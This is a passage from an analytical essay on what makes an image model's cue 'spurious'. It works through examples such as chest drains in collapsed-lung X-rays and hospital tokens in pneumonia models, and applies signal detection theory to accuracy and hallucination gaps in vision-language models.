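*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed an existing model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team measured the model's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a random X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than a random one without. Guessing would give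 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated collapses, which can be fatal, than on treated ones, which are usually harmless.

This is another gap between different sets of pictures, so it doesn't prove that the model relies on the drains. The team expected the labels to be more accurate for X-rays with drains, and wrong labels would lower the AUC for X-rays without them. The three figures also aren't quite consistent. If they all used the same X-rays of uncollapsed lungs for comparison, the overall AUC would be 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87.

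Later studies report similar results. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), the AUC differed significantly between men and women when the test set had the natural distribution of drains, but not when both sexes had drains equally often. The paper concludes that reliance on drains causes much of the difference between the sexes. That is plausible, but balancing the drains would also shrink the difference if lungs with drains were easier to diagnose. A hospital may never notice the problem, because the usual audits compare only groups that appear in patients' records, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out.

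Even if we assume that the model relies on the drain, researchers would disagree about whether that makes the drain spurious.

### What "causally relevant" can mean

A cue can be causally relevant because it affects the model's answer, is causally connected to the target in the world, or helps make the label true. For example, snow may affect whether a model reports a dog sled. It is also causally connected to dog sleds in the world, since it is one of the reasons people use them. But snow doesn't help make the label true, because a dog sled on bare grass is still a dog sled. Dogs do help make it true, because a sled that never had anything to do with dogs wouldn't be a dog sled.

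An accuracy gap is, at best, evidence that the cue affects the model's answer. It isn't evidence about the other two, because it uses only pictures that contain the target. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and 80 of those 100 also show a tube. The model recognises the collapsed lung in 72 of the 80 X-rays with a tube and 12 of the 20 without one. Its accuracy is 90% with a tube and 60% without, so the accuracy gap is 30 percentage points.

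We don't know how many of the other 900 X-rays show a tube. If 45 do, then 80 of the 125 X-rays with a tube also show a collapsed lung, and the tube is a strong sign of one. If 720 do, the tube is equally common with and without a collapsed lung, so there is no correlation that could be spurious. The accuracy gap is 30 points in both cases. SpurLens prompts GPT-4 for things that commonly appear with the target, so it assumes that its cues are correlated with the target, but the gap doesn't test this.

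### Correlation without causation

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. It may have arisen by chance, or a third factor may affect both variables. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, attributes this definition to the economist Herbert Simon (1954). Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, cite Judea Pearl's 2009 book *Causality* for it.

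By this definition, the chest drain isn't spurious, because the collapse is the reason for the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain "non-causal" because it is a treatment. The drain doesn't cause the collapse, but a good cue doesn't have to cause its target. Radiologists recognise a collapsed lung by the visible edge where it has pulled away from the chest wall, and that edge is also an effect of the collapse.

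The storm drain near a fire hydrant, on the other hand, would be a spurious cue. Neither causes the other, and they appear together because of how cities build streets. The drain would still be spurious if every hydrant in the world stood next to one.

Bell and Wang give an example of a spurious correlation that is also dependable. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide wouldn't change the moonlight, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense. But the correlation is stable from year to year, and someone could use moonlight to predict the tides reasonably well. Clouds would interfere, and the relationship isn't a straight line, since tides are large at both full and new moon.

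### Informative words and necessary words

Some of the most precise work on this question is about language. Eisenstein discusses a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that a word is spuriously correlated with a label whenever the word alone helps predict it. If reviewers tend to like pizza, this definition would make both "pizza" and "amazing" spurious in the review "the pizza was amazing". But changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" doesn't. Eisenstein calls a word and a label *counterfactually invariant* when changing the word never changes the label.

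He uses a toy model to show that a word can predict the label without affecting it. Half of the reviews are about pizza and half are about sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 describes the reviewers' tastes:

- share of pizza reviews that are positive = (1 + α) / 2
- share of sushi reviews that are positive = (1 − α) / 2

If α is 0.6, then 80% of the pizza reviews and 20% of the sushi reviews are positive. A model could learn to use the food as a cue, and it would then do badly in a city where α is negative.

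A word can also affect the label without predicting it. Suppose half of the positive reviews say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't delicious". "Wasn't" and "delicious" are then equally common in positive and negative reviews, but changing either one reverses the meaning. Someone who checked only how single words correlate with the label would therefore miss both. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can meaningfully define spuriousness without knowledge of the subject.

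Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two ways in which a feature can matter:

- The *probability of necessity* is the probability that an example would lose its label if the feature were different.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that an example without the feature or the label would gain the label if it had the feature.

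The name "Spielberg" in a film review has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. The word "not" often has a high probability of necessity, because removing it can turn a contradiction into an agreement. But its probability of sufficiency is low, because adding it to a random sentence usually doesn't create a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so "not" is highly spurious even though a perfect reader has to use it. They also acknowledge that, applied strictly, their definition makes nearly every feature spurious, since context can change the effect of any word.

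The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is more useful than the definition. The chest drain is irrelevant because drawing or erasing one on an X-ray doesn't change whether the lung has collapsed. The dogs in front of a dog sled are closer to necessary. Without dogs, it may be just a sled, though adding dogs to an empty street doesn't create a dog sled. If a model stops reporting a dog sled after someone erases the dogs, the model relies on the dogs, but its new answer may be right.

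Joshi and colleagues also found that the size of a gap can depend heavily on the test examples. They tested whether RoBERTa-large, a language model, could tell if one sentence follows from another. The suspected cue was that the two sentences share most of their words, which can lead a model to answer "yes" without considering the grammar. On a test called HANS, accuracy on such pairs was 99.9% when the second sentence followed from the first and 56.2% when it didn't, a gap of 43.7 points. On similar pairs from MNLI, the dataset the model was trained on, accuracy was 97.1% and 93.6%, a gap of only 3.5 points. HANS contains grammar that is rare in MNLI, so unfamiliar sentence structures may have caused some of the errors on HANS.

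### Reliable in one place and not in another

Machine learning researchers often care less about causation than about whether a cue will keep working. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a cue that worked very well in some hospitals but not in others. They combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where only 1.2% did. Ranking these X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

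A model trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Another network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital.

Zech and colleagues made their heatmaps to find out which parts of an X-ray reveal the hospital. The heatmaps show that the token identifies the hospital. They don't show that the pneumonia model used the token, although Bell and Wang describe the model as detecting the token instead of the disease.

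Another of their experiments is better evidence that pneumonia models use the hospital in some way. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. In one set, both sources had the same rate of pneumonia. In others, one source had about ten times the rate of the other. Models trained on the unequal sets did better on new X-rays from the same sources, but this advantage disappeared on X-rays from Indiana. Since the training sets differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from, the models had probably learned to recognise the source and adjust their predictions to it.

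The token neither causes pneumonia nor results from it, and it doesn't help predict pneumonia at a new hospital. This makes it different from the chest drain and the moonlight. The table compares all three with the moon's phase, which affects the tides and predicts them reliably.

| | Reliable where people use it | Unreliable where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| **One causes the other** | The moon's phase as a cue for the tide | A chest drain as a cue for a collapsed lung, in untreated patients |
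| **Neither causes the other** | Moonlight as a cue for the tide | The metal token as a cue for pneumonia, at a new hospital |

The cues in the bottom row are spurious under the statistical definition, while those in the right-hand column are spurious under a definition based on reliability. The two definitions give the same result for the token and the moon's phase but different results for the drain and the moonlight. Eisenstein mentions the argument that correlations without a causal basis are less likely to hold when the setting changes, which would bring the definitions closer together. That may be a good rule of thumb, but the drain and the moonlight are exceptions.

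A cue can also be spurious in one setting and not in another, even when the cue and the model stay the same. The token is a very good cue for new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and the chest drain is a good cue on a ward full of treated patients.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, include the setting in their definition. They divide the model's input into core features and a possible spurious feature, here called the cue. The cue is spurious if it adds information about the label during training but not in use:

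- in training: P(label | core, cue) ≠ P(label | core)
- in use: P(label | core, cue) = P(label | core)

In the chest drain example, the core features would be the visible signs of the collapsed lung. If a hospital uses the model only on untreated patients, none of them has a drain, so the drain adds no information and is spurious. On a ward with treated patients, the drain may add information when the edge of the lung is hard to see, and then it isn't spurious.

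This is clearer than asking whether a cue is reliable in general, but someone still has to decide which features are core. Tanaka and colleagues could do this because their models predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem, and both algorithms use only the order of the values they find. Stretching the values without changing their order therefore doesn't affect the algorithms. When the team did this, one model's R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, fell from 0.85 to 0.23, so the model had clearly used information that the algorithms ignore. Nobody has an equally clear rule for which parts of a street photograph are core features of a hydrant.

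The definition also leaves out some harmful cues. If the core features leave some doubt about the label and the cue's correlation reverses in use, the cue still adds information, so it isn't spurious by this definition. But a model that learned the original correlation would do even worse than if the correlation had disappeared.

"Shortcut" has the same problem as "spurious". Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, say the field has no unified definition and list three uses: a feature that fails when the data changes, one with no causal connection to the label, and one that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. They add their own definition, which compares the errors a model makes when two features point to different answers. Under this definition, if some feature always gives the right answer, every model that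 is right only some of the time has a shortcut. Finding shortcuts in nearly every class would then show only that the model makes mistakes.

### Four reasons to object to a cue

Bell and Wang examined how researchers use the word "spurious". They found 287 relevant papers about spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, of which only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The rest mostly relied on one or more of four ideas about what a model should do, which Bell and Wang call *frames*. The table applies each frame to the chest drain.

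| A model should use only correlations that... | Papers | Is the chest drain spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| hold for new data (generalisability) | 126 | Yes for untreated patients, but not for new X-rays from the same collection |
| are relevant to the task (relevance) | 104 | Yes if the task is to find new collapses, but not if it is to find everyone treated for one |
| do no social or ethical harm (harmfulness) | 80 | Yes if it leads the model to miss untreated patients |
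| a person would use (human-likeness) | 53 | Probably not, since a radiologist who saw the drain would also suspect a collapse |

These verdicts on the chest drain fit Bell and Wang's conclusion that spuriousness depends on what people expect from a model, though the verdicts are not theirs. Bell and Wang also criticise each of the frames. No correlation holds in every possible setting, so a researcher who appeals to generalisability has to say which settings matter, and few do. Human-likeness isn't always a good standard either, because people differ in how they see and developers often want a model to do better than people.

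Relevance can depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. One ImageNet photograph shows an angler holding a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has a label for tench but none for anglers, so only the fish counts as relevant. If the label were "angler", the fish would be context.

Their example of harmfulness is a system that detects abusive comments. Minority groups receive a lot of abuse online, so mentions of these groups have a real and stable correlation with abuse. A system that uses this correlation will also flag harmless comments that mention them. Many people would object to its use even though the correlation is reliable.

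SpurLens mostly uses the relevance frame. A storm drain passes its filters because it is separate from the hydrant, so the drain counts as irrelevant before anyone measures a gap. The other three frames require information the pipeline doesn't collect, such as where people will use the model or what harm its mistakes would do.

### Two explanations for the same gap

A researcher who prefers the statistical definition also has to find out why the cue and the target appear together, which can't be determined from the accuracy gap or the rest of the data it comes from. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, suppose that a small object appears on the X-rays of 80 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung and 45 of the 900 patients without one. Here are two causal diagrams that could produce these numbers.

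**Treatment**

- collapsed lung → object
- collapsed lung → model's answer
- object → model's answer

**Ward**

- ward → collapsed lung
- ward → object
- collapsed lung → model's answer
- object → model's answer

In the treatment diagram, the object is a tube that doctors insert in 80% of patients with a collapsed lung and, for other reasons, in 5% of patients without one.

In the ward diagram, the object is a marker that one ward puts on every X-ray and the other never uses. The ward with the marker specialises in lung injuries, and 80 of its 125 patients have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 of 875 in the other ward.

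Both diagrams produce the same four groups of patients:

| | Object | No object |
|---|---|---|
| **Collapsed lung** | 80 | 20 |
| **No collapsed lung** | 45 | 855 |

If the model responds to the lung and the object in the same way in both cases, its answers will be the same too. It will recognise 90% of the collapsed lungs with the object and 60% of those without, a gap of 30 points, and its hallucination rates will also match across the two cases. But under the statistical definition only the marker is spurious, because the ward explains both the marker and the number of collapsed lungs, whereas the collapse led to the tube. More X-rays of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two cases, and neither would a different statistic, because any number calculated from these data would be the same under both diagrams.

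Erasing the object from the X-rays wouldn't help either. It would show that the model uses the object, but it would lower accuracy equally in both cases, because it changes only the picture, not the patient. The researcher needs other information, such as which ward each patient was in or whether the object appeared only after the collapse. In practice, a doctor could probably identify the object by looking at it.

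Controlling for a third factor doesn't always show whether a correlation is spurious. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which looks for spurious correlations in the memory of AI agents, first checks whether a correlation disappears when a suspected confounder is held fixed. But the correlation would also disappear if that factor were a step between cause and effect. Suppose a collapsed lung leads a doctor to order treatment, and the order leads to a tube. Among patients with the same order, the tube may no longer be correlated with the collapse, even though the collapse caused it. The paper acknowledges that this kind of test can't rule out every alternative and adds a second test that uses an intervention.

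Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, study why people prefer some texts to others. They use both statistical tests and judgment to identify spurious features, which predict people's choices without capturing the quality the researchers want to measure. For example, first-person stories might get more votes only because horror prompts attract both first-person stories and votes. The researchers can control for genre, but they note that this also changes the question, because the model then predicts preferences among stories of the same genre.

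They ask a language model to judge whether each feature reflects the quality of a text or merely its context and how it was selected. SpurLens relies on GPT-4 for a similar judgment. GPT-4 wrongly accepted "vegetable" as a spurious cue for carrots, and a large accuracy gap can't correct such an error.

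## Is it a mistake to use surrounding objects as evidence?

A parked car hides all but the rounded top of a red object at the kerb. The object could be a fire hydrant, a bollard or a litter bin. A storm drain next to it makes a hydrant more likely, so a model that uses the drain as evidence may be making a good inference, even if the drain is "spurious" under some definitions.

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the drain should matter. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

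odds of a hydrant = odds given the surroundings × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the visible part is to look the way it does if there is a hydrant than if there isn't. In an invented example, hydrants appear in 20% of pictures with a storm drain and 2% of pictures without one. The likelihood ratio is 12 for the rounded top and 10,000 for a hydrant in plain view, whatever the surroundings. The table shows the resulting probability of a hydrant.

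| | Only the top visible | In plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Storm drain | 75% | 99.96% |
| No storm drain | 20% | 99.5% |

Someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should answer "yes" for the half-hidden object next to the drain and "no" for an identical one elsewhere. They would have a positive accuracy gap without reasoning badly. But the drain adds almost no evidence when the hydrant is in plain view, so a large gap for clear hydrants would suggest that a model gives the surroundings too much weight.

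### How context affects people

In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used pictures of a simulated home to test how context affects people's ability to recognise objects. They marked an object's location, showed the picture for a fifth of a second and asked people to name the object. People did better with normal surroundings than with a plain or noisy background, especially when the object was small. They did worse when the object floated or stood somewhere unlikely. When a small object floated somewhere unlikely, people did much worse than with no surroundings. Making an object two to four times its normal size also lowered accuracy, although larger objects are usually easier to recognise.

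The paper also gives results for photographs, including some where researchers had pasted the object into a different scene. The table shows the percentage of objects people named correctly. Sizes are in degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide).

| Object size | Original scene | Pasted into a suitable scene | Pasted into an unsuitable scene | Almost no surroundings |
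|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1° | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 1.75–2.25° | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| 3.5–4.5° | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| 7–9° | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |

Compared with almost no surroundings, the original scene raised people's accuracy by 46 points for the smallest objects and 11 for the largest, while an unsuitable scene lowered it at every size. Some of this drop comes from pasting the object into a new scene, because people also did worse with large objects pasted into suitable scenes than with almost no surroundings. But both kinds of pasted picture have unnatural edges, and people were still 12 to 27 points less accurate with unsuitable scenes than with suitable ones.

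Surroundings can help people identify an object even when no part of it is visible. Zhang, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Lift-the-flap*, covered one object in each of 573 COCO photographs with a black box and blurred the rest. People could click to reveal small areas around the box, then named the hidden object in one word of their choice. They were right 36.7% of the time after one click and 48.4% after eight. In a laboratory version without blurring or clicks, four people were right 56.3% of the time after looking for 1.6 seconds. A random guess among COCO's 80 categories would be right 1.25% of the time.

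People in this experiment knew that something was behind the box, so they had to decide what it was, not whether it was there. Inferring an object from its surroundings can count as a success or an error, depending on the question. When Hosseini and colleagues deleted a target from a picture and asked whether it was there, they counted every "yes" as a hallucination.

Both teams also built neural networks that roughly reproduced the human results, although these networks are much older than today's multimodal models. Bomatter and colleagues' network made one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its surroundings. It gave more weight to the object-only prediction when it was confident about the object, which is similar to weighting evidence by Bayes' rule.

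### Sensitivity and criterion

These experiments don't show how context helps. It might make people better at telling a hydrant from a bin, or it might just make them readier to say "hydrant" on a street. Signal detection theory separates these effects. *Sensitivity* is how well someone tells presence from absence, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they need before they say "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

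- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the perception accuracy and F is the hallucination rate. The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.7%) is about 2. A negative criterion means someone says "yes" readily.

Perception accuracy alone can't separate the two, as the earlier example of a model that always outputs "yes" shows. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes a similar distinction for hallucinations, which can come from poor sensitivity or from too low a criterion.

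Psychologists have debated whether people detect objects better in scenes that suit them. Leroy, Faure and Spotorno (2020), in *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects*, describe how Biederman and colleagues gave people the name of an object and then asked whether it was in a scene. Sensitivity seemed to be higher when the object suited the scene. However, people also gave more false alarms in suitable scenes, and Biederman and colleagues had calculated sensitivity using the combined false alarms from suitable and unsuitable scenes. When Hollingworth and Henderson reran the study and kept the false alarms separate, the advantage disappeared. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, also mention that researchers later had difficulty replicating the early effects.

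Leroy and colleagues instead asked people to name both the scene and the object. People were right 65% of the time when the two matched and 46% when they didn't. A smaller difference remained when the scene and the object were in separate pictures, with 65% right for matching pairs and 52% for mismatched ones. To reduce the effect of guessing, the team removed wrong answers that suited the other picture, such as "goat" for a cow on a mountain.

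This removes unlucky guesses but not lucky ones. Leroy and colleagues argue that lucky guesses are unlikely when people can use any word, but people in the *Lift-the-flap* experiment could also use any word, and they often guessed correctly. More reassuringly, the results were similar when Leroy and colleagues subtracted the rate of such guesses from the accuracy. They conclude that a suitable scene reduces the evidence people need to match what they see to a known category. This is more like changing a criterion than seeing the object more clearly.

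### Applying this to SpurLens

When the cue is present, Qwen2-VL has an accuracy of 95.3% and a hallucination rate of 13.5% on COCO, which gives a sensitivity of 2.78 and a criterion of −0.29. Without the cue, accuracy is 80.1% and the hallucination rate is 1.8%, which gives a sensitivity of 2.94 and a criterion of +0.63. The model is about equally good at telling whether an object is present with or without the cue, but it is much more likely to answer "yes" when the cue is there.

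Combining the false alarms, as Biederman and colleagues did, would hide this. Using the average hallucination rate of 7.65% for both groups would give a sensitivity of 3.10 with the cue and 2.27 without it, so the cue would seem to help the model see the target.

Whether the shift is sensible depends on how strongly the cue predicts the target. If the evidence has a normal distribution with the same variance whether or not the target is there, someone who wants the fewest errors should set the criterion at

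c = −ln(odds) / d′

where "odds" means the odds of the target before looking for it. We can reverse the formula to find the odds for which a given criterion would be best:

odds = e^(−c × d′)

Qwen2-VL's criterion would be optimal if the odds that the target is present were 2.2 with the cue and 0.16 without it. The shift in criterion is therefore optimal if the cue multiplies those odds by about 14. If misses are worse than hallucinations, both odds change by the same factor, so the multiplier is still about 14.

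The table gives the same calculation for all five models, with the cue present and then absent.

| Model | Hallucination rate (%) | Sensitivity | Criterion | Optimal if the cue multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 13.5 / 1.8 | 2.8 / 2.9 | −0.3 / +0.6 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 3.4 / 3.8 | −0.2 / +0.8 | 45 |
| Llama-3.2 | 18.1 / 3.8 | 2.6 / 2.6 | −0.4 / +0.5 | 9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 21.8 / 2.7 | 2.5 / 2.8 | −0.5 / +0.5 | 14 |
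| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2 / 1.4 | 2.4 / 2.7 | 0.0 / +0.9 | 10 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Hosseini and colleagues chose the cues for accuracy and hallucination separately, so Qwen2-VL's cue for birds is a leaf in one test and a pond in the other. Choosing the largest gap in each test exaggerates the shift. The pictures also differ between the tests, and the rates are averages over classes, which may differ widely in sensitivity.

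The equal-variance assumption may be wrong too. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal variances in every language model it tested, with slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 where equal variances would give 1, though it tested answers to questions, not pictures. Qwen2-VL's two results would have the same sensitivity if its slope were about 0.83, and with a lower slope, sensitivity would be slightly higher with the cue. We therefore shouldn't read much into the small differences in the table.

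Waterbirds avoids some of these problems because it uses the same cue for both rates. It contains waterbirds and landbirds that researchers pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Hosseini and colleagues asked a Qwen model, presumably Qwen2-VL, whether each picture contained a waterbird. On water, the model recognised 94.6% of the waterbirds but also called 36.0% of the landbirds waterbirds. On land, the rates were 81.4% and 4.0%. The criterion changed from −0.62 on water to +0.43 on land, while sensitivity rose from 1.96 to 2.65.

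So the model is more likely to predict "waterbird" when there is water, but also worse at telling the birds apart there. Hosseini and colleagues see the gaps as a clear sign of spurious correlations but warn that the artificial pictures could also cause errors. Unlike the COCO averages, this result can't come from choosing a different cue for each rate.

### When the same shift helps or harms

Even if Qwen2-VL adjusts its criterion in the right direction, it may adjust it by the wrong amount. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by giving language models a base rate in the prompt and having them classify texts. Base models, which haven't been trained further to become assistants, changed their criterion too little. After further training, two of the models, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2, changed it too much, and the size of the change depended on the wording. Image models may behave differently,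 but we can't assume that they use co-occurrence rates correctly.

Shifting a prediction because of a surrounding object can also be right in one place and wrong in another. Suppose we have 1,000 pictures from each of three towns, and half of each town's pictures contain a hydrant. In the first town, a storm drain appears in 80% of the pictures with a hydrant and 20% of those without one, so the odds of a hydrant are 16 times as high in pictures with a drain as in pictures without one. In the second, a drain appears in half of each group. In the third, the first town's percentages are reversed.

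The table compares two models. The first has Qwen2-VL's average COCO rates, and the second ignores the drain. The second model has the average sensitivity and criterion of the first, so it finds 89.6% of the hydrants and hallucinates one 5.5% of the time.

| Pictures with a drain: hydrant / no hydrant | Errors when using the drain | Errors when ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 59 | 79 |
| 50% / 50% | 100 | 79 |
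| 20% / 80% | 140 | 79 |

Using the drain prevents 20 errors in the first town, adds about 20 in the second and adds about 60 in the third. The model and its accuracy gap of 15.2 points are the same in all three. For towns between the first two, the model that uses the drain makes as many errors as the other model when the drain multiplies the odds by about 3.5, so it would still do better where the association is much weaker than it assumes.

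Co-occurrence rates change in practice, which is why recognising the hospital helped the pneumonia models on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH but not on those from Indiana. Someone who knows the new rate can adjust a model's answers, but if no one notices the change, the model keeps using the old criterion.

### Why using context can still be wrong

There are good reasons to object to using context even where it reduces the total number of errors. Hosseini and colleagues ask models "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?", not whether the scene is a likely place for one. On this view, a model that can't see a hydrant shouldn't report one, however likely it is.

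This objection is strongest when someone will combine the model's answer with other information. A city inspector who already knows that a street has storm drains might treat a "yes" as independent evidence for a hydrant and so count the drains twice. Qwen2-VL answers "yes" more often when the cue is present, but at its average rates, that "yes" should multiply the odds of a hydrant by only 95.3 / 13.5 = 7, compared with 80.1 / 1.8 = 45 when the cue is absent.

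A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" can't report uncertainty. If it can see only the red top of what might be a fire hydrant, it has to guess, and ignoring the surrounding street would make the guess worse. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a theory that scoring answers only as right or wrong encourages models to guess rather than express uncertainty. Allowing "I can't tell" as an answer would help distinguish models that mistake a likely hydrant for a visible one from models that guess only because they have to.

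Using context also moves errors to unusual scenes. In the first town, the model that uses the drain misses 20 of the 100 hydrants without one, while the model that ignores it misses about 10. This may be a poor trade if the unusual cases matter most. A pedestrian on a motorway is unlikely, but a driver who fails to notice one may kill them. Bayes' rule gives only a probability, so someone still has to decide how likely a pedestrian must be before the car brakes.

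Li and colleagues tested models on 50 simple questions about COCO pictures, then changed the object in each question while keeping the pictures the same. For example, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat at a baseball field. The new objects were either present but unexpected or absent but plausible. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 100 to 61, and three other models' scores fell from at least 96 to about 58. Guessing would give about 50. In other examples, GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office and reported a nonexistent ball on a baseball field.

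The team argue that low-level visual difficulty can't explain the fall because the pictures were identical. But the objects differed, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be much smaller than the bat. Size is also a problem in their full benchmark of 2,000 questions, where the unexpected objects all cover less of the picture than the median object. Based on the published scores, GPT-5 found roughly 71% of the unexpected objects and reported 13% of the absent ones. Missing a prominent train is better evidence of a mistake, since the surroundings should hardly matter when an object is in plain view.

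### What hallucinations add

A positive accuracy gap can occur even when the cue only helps, since the model might do just as badly without the cue if it had never learned to use it. In a hallucination gap, by contrast, the additional "yes" answers are errors if the labels are right, and a small or blurry target can't have caused them. A hallucination gap is therefore stronger evidence of harmful reliance, although the same tendency to answer "yes" may prevent misses elsewhere, as in the first town.

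Hosseini and colleagues report that hallucinations on COCO are at least five times as common with the cue for every model, although their figures give a factor of 4.8 for Llama-3.2 and between 7 and 23 for the others. Some of the increase comes from picking the largest of many gaps. If Qwen2-VL hallucinates in about 3% of the pictures overall, the earlier formula puts the largest gap expected by chance at about 4 points, while the reported gap is 11.7.

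The increase also occurs when the model describes a picture instead of answering a yes-or-no question. Hosseini and colleagues had Qwen2-VL describe COCO pictures in detail, and it mentioned the absent target in 8.8% of descriptions when the picture contained the cue and 1.4% when it didn't. The prompt didn't name the target, so its wording can't have suggested that object.

A large increase may still account for few of a model's hallucinations. If β is the share of pictures without the target that contain the cue, then

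HR = (1 − β) × HR(without cue) + β × HR(with cue)

Hosseini and colleagues argue that β and the hallucination rate without the cue are both close to zero, so HR / β is approximately the rate with the cue. Their COCO figures don't support this approximation. If β is 1%, Qwen2-VL's overall rate is 1.9%, and dividing by β gives 192%, which is impossible for a rate. In this example, 93% of the hallucinations happen without the cue because few pictures contain it.

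A small hallucination gap doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the cue. Qwen2-VL's accuracy gap for dogs with and without a collar is 21.8 points, but its hallucination gap is only 3.7. Suppose its sensitivity to dogs is 3.5 and it recognises 75% of dogs without a collar. Changing the criterion to raise this to 96.8% would increase its hallucination rate only from 0.2% to 5.0%. The accuracy gap could therefore exist because the collar changes the criterion, or because dogs with visible collars are closer to the camera.

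Hallucination gaps have their own confounders. Besides unlabelled targets, pictures with the cue may contain more things that look like the target. For COCO, Hosseini and colleagues tested for hallucinations on pictures of things from the same broad category as the target, such as other food when the target is a sandwich. Mustard is the strongest hallucination cue for sandwiches in four of the five models, with gaps from 31.3 to 67.7 points. COCO has a separate category for hot dogs, so many of these pictures probably show a hot dog with mustard. A model that calls the hot dog a sandwich may not be using the mustard at all.

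Images with and without the cue can also differ in the rest of the scene. A microwave is the strongest hallucination cue for an oven in Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, but a picture with a microwave usually also shows cupboards, a worktop and a sink. The model may be responding to the whole kitchen, in which case it would still report an oven if someone removed the microwave from the picture.

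## Which tests would tell the explanations apart?

A positive accuracy gap has at least five possible explanations. It may be due to chance, the pictures without the cue may be harder, their labels may be worse, or the model may rely on the cue in a useful or harmful way. Reliance counts as useful if it prevents more errors than it causes where people use the model, and as harmful if it causes more. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five tests.

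| Explanation | Fresh sample | Matched comparison | Removing the cue | Inserting the cue where the target is absent | Setting where cue and target no longer go together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance** | No gap on average | No gap on average, if the pictures are new | No effect | No effect | No gap on average |
| **Harder pictures** | Gap stays | Gap shrinks or disappears | No effect | No effect | Gap stays if pictures without the cue are still harder |
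| **Faulty labels** | Gap stays if the labelling method is the same | Gap mostly stays | No effect | No effect | Gap depends on the new labels |
| **Useful reliance** | Gap stays | Part of the gap stays | More misses, mainly of unclear targets | More hallucinations | Cue tends to add errors, but people don't use the model there |
| **Harmful reliance** | Gap stays | Part of the gap stays | More misses, perhaps even of clear targets | More hallucinations | Cue tends to add errors, and people do use the model there |

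Several explanations can be true at once, so a test may only show how much of the gap each one accounts for. Removing or inserting the cue can show that the model relies on it, but whether that reliance is useful depends on where people use the model.

### Dogs and collars: a fresh sample

Qwen2-VL's accuracy on COCO is 21.8 percentage points higher for dogs with a visible collar than for dogs without one. The test results for dogs and collars below are hypothetical.

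A developer collects 1,000 new dog photographs, half of them with a visible collar. The model finds 480 of the 500 dogs with collars (96.0%) and 392 of the 500 without (78.4%). The gap is 17.6 points, with a standard error of about 2. As with a split sample, the developer chose the cue before collecting the test data, so picking the best of many cues can't have inflated the gap. The result rules out chance but not the other four explanations.

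### Matching and weighting

The developer then divides the dogs by size:

| | Collar visible | No collar visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Large dogs** | 392 of 400 found (98%) | 147 of 150 found (98%) |
| **Small dogs** | 88 of 100 found (88%) | 245 of 350 found (70%) |

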